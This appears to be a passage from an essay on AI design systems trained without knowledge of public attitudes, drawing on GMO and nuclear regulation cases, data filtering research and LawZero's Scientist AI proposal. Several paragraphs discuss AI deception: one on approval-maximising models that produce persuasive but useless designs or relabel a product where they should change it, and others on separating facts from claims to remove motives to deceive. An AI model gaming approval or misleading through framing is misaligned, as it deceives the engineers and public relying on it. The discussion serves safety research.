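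An AI may know which feature of a design people could object to, but not how strict they will be about it. For example, biologists knew that an antibiotic-resistance marker gene might in principle spread to bacteria, so an AI could have worked out how to remove the gene and how much extra breeding that would take. It would not have known whether regulators and buyers would insist on removing it.

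The gene's species of origin presents a harder problem, because the system would have no information that this feature mattered to the public, and so no reason to prepare a version that used only potato genes. In terms of the margin of acceptability a(x, t), the system would lack both a number for the minimum level of consent and information about which parts of the design x affect the margin.

The second kind of ignorance makes it much harder to prepare alternatives. Suppose a design has 20 features with three possible settings each. If people object to one feature and the engineers know which, they need only three versions, one for each setting. If they don't know which, they need 41: the original and two alternatives for each of the 20 features. If people object to a combination of two features, the engineers need another 760 versions. A computer could easily produce all 801 designs, but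 no town would vote on each of them.

Even this assumes the feature is on the list. An engineer listing a reactor's features might include its power, pressure and fuel, but would probably not think of who monitors its safety, which mattered to people in the survey experiment with imaginary power plants.

### Attitudes hidden in engineering standards

An AI taught only science would still learn something about public attitudes from codes and standards, which record earlier decisions about what was acceptable. But it could learn a constraint without the reason for it, and the constraint could be out of date.

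American radiation rules may soon provide an example. For about 50 years, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required plants and hospitals to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when doses are already below the legal limits. According to Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, ALARA is based on the linear no-threshold model, the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, however small. But science alone cannot determine how much effort to reduce exposure is "reasonable".

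The NRC now wants to abandon ALARA but keep the dose limits, McDermott (2026) reported in July in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*. The commission was still preparing the change in late August, according to Brumfiel (2026) in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule*. Its chairman told reporters that he did not expect major changes at existing large reactors, but that companies designing smaller ones could move faster.

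Suppose designers have routinely aimed for a quarter of the dose limit. About 6 centimetres of concrete halve the dose of gamma rays from cobalt-60, a common source of radiation in reactors, so their walls would be about 12 centimetres thicker than the limit requires. A system trained on their drawings could learn this thickness as normal practice and continue to add the extra concrete after the rule had gone. The system could not determine whether this wasted money or whether people near the plant still wanted the lowest possible dose, in which case the old rule would match their wishes better than the new one.

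Plant breeding papers published after 2004 often describe crops without antibiotic-resistance markers, because European law was phasing out many of those markers. An AI that knew only the science might conclude that the markers worked badly, and avoid them even in a country that allowed them.

Existing tools learn from texts like these. Atomic Canyon, which makes AI for the nuclear industry, bases its model on more than 50 million pages of NRC documents, according to Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025). Another company, Everstar, has a tool that looks up and cites source documents as it writes. The American Nuclear Society reports in *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* that in one test these documents included federal regulations. Looking rules up lets a developer replace an outdated one without retraining the model, but it would not correct tendencies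 the model had learned from old designs.

Developers could also try to remove human attitudes from the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a similar method on medicine. They trained classifiers to find medical words and phrases, and kept language models from learning from that text. Their largest filtered models scored about the same as guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The method worked better on larger models.

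Knowledge of public attitudes is probably harder to filter out of training data than medical knowledge. A table of wall thicknesses contains no opinions, yet ALARA may have influenced every number in it, and deleting the table would also remove information the system needs. A model can also learn from the little that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from a few phrases scattered through English documents. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering worked against dangerous biological knowledge, but noted that it works less well against toxic language or willingness to follow harmful requests. Neither paper tried to remove knowledge of public attitudes.

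Leakage weakens the safety argument somewhat, but data on how thick people make walls contains little of what a system would need to deceive them.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

The simplest remedy is for people to write the constraints and revise them when attitudes change. A science-only AI could use Europe's limit of 20 inserted nucleotides, for example, as written. *AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an "Engineer AI" that would design devices together with proofs of their safety, and assumes that it would need to discuss requirements with users. But those discussions would also teach the system about its users, which a science-only AI is supposed to avoid. People can also write down only the objections they have thought of, and few engineers would have foreseen that people would object to the camera in Google Glass even when it was not recording.

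The people who write the constraints may also concentrate on whatever is easy to measure. Bisht and colleagues argue that work with AI scientists encourages the McNamara fallacy, which is to measure what is easy to measure and treat everything else as unimportant. In their example, an AI can search for new battery materials that conduct ions well, but scientists have to decide whether to prioritise that over recyclability or ease of manufacture. They also cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers, while the range of topics studied shrinks by about 5 percent. The comparison does not prove that AI narrowed the research, since scientists with plenty of data may be both more productive and more likely to use AI.

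If Bisht and colleagues are right, giving an AI knowledge of people would not be enough to make it consider public acceptability. The AI scientists they criticise have learned from vast amounts of human writing, but users still direct them towards problems with a numerical score. Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, add that scientific work involves value judgments, such as whether a false alarm is worse than a missed danger. They want scientists and the public to settle such questions through debate, and they consider prediction machines poorly suited to it.

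As another remedy, the system could return several designs and state the probability of a change in attitudes at which each becomes the best, as in the power plant example, where the best choice changed at 20 and 35 percent. The company would then supply its own estimate. This deals fairly well with uncertainty about how strict people will be. But the system can calculate these thresholds only if it has information about what the company would have to change after public opinion turned. For example, it could include the price of quieter turbine blades only if somebody had told it that noise might become a problem.

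A company could also use an AI without knowledge of public attitudes for the design, and learn those attitudes from surveys or a separate AI model. A survey with open questions can reveal an objection the engineers missed. But neither source reliably predicts public opinion decades ahead.

Suppose the best language model, with a typical error of about 7 percentage points, estimates public support for 1,000 designs. If all the designs are equally popular and the errors are independent, the top design will seem about 23 points more popular than it is. Although the designing system knows nothing about people, choosing the highest score still favors designs whose support the language model overestimates. It would be safer to use the estimates only to reject clearly unpopular designs, then test the chosen one in a new survey.

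Giving the designing system a model of public attitudes would let it spot objections early, but it would bring back the problem from the transit example. Hubinger warns that a model trained to maximise approval may offer ideas that sound convincing but turn out to be useless, and that this is hardest to notice when the flaws take a long time to appear, which for a reactor might be decades. Such a system could also find that changing a product's description is easier than changing the product. It might, for example, call gene editing "precision breeding" and leave the plant as it was.

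### Predicting people without wanting anything

LawZero, a research organisation led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is trying to avoid deception with a system called Scientist AI, proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Unlike a science-only AI, which would lack the knowledge needed to deceive people, Scientist AI is meant to have that knowledge but no goals that would give it a reason to deceive.

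*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating facts from claims before training. If a 1977 leaflet called a reactor dangerous, the system would learn that a certain group made this claim that year. It would treat the actual danger as an unknown and estimate it from all the evidence. This should allow it to predict what opponents will say without repeating their claims as facts. The central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of whether it will rain in Montreal on a certain day in 2030.

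Training rewards the Predictor only for the accuracy of its answers, not for their effects, so it should have no reason to exaggerate a design's popularity to please the engineer who asks. It would also not object to a bad design. LawZero says the Predictor could predict whether an action is likely to violate a moral principle but would not care about the principle, so people would still have to judge whether a design is ethically acceptable.

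LawZero is still developing the system. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, but they have not yet supplied a method for separating facts from claims. Their proof does not cover mistakes caused by too little data, which is the usual problem with forecasts of opinion ten years ahead. It also does not prevent a company from asking about thousands of designs and building the one with the highest predicted approval. That search could bring back persuasive but poor designs even if the Predictor had no goal of misleading anyone.

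A forecast can also change the opinion it describes. If a company predicted publicly that 60 percent of a town would reject its reactor, opponents might gain confidence and supporters might stay at home. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues plan to train their system on questions about what would happen if it gave various answers, but they say that checking such predictions accurately remains an open problem.

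They also suggest that a safe public version might refuse all questions about how agents behave, so that nobody could ask how an expert chemist would make an illegal drug. Voters are agents too, so unless LawZero made an exception, an engineer using the public version could ask whether a reactor's cooling would fail but not whether the town would accept the reactor.
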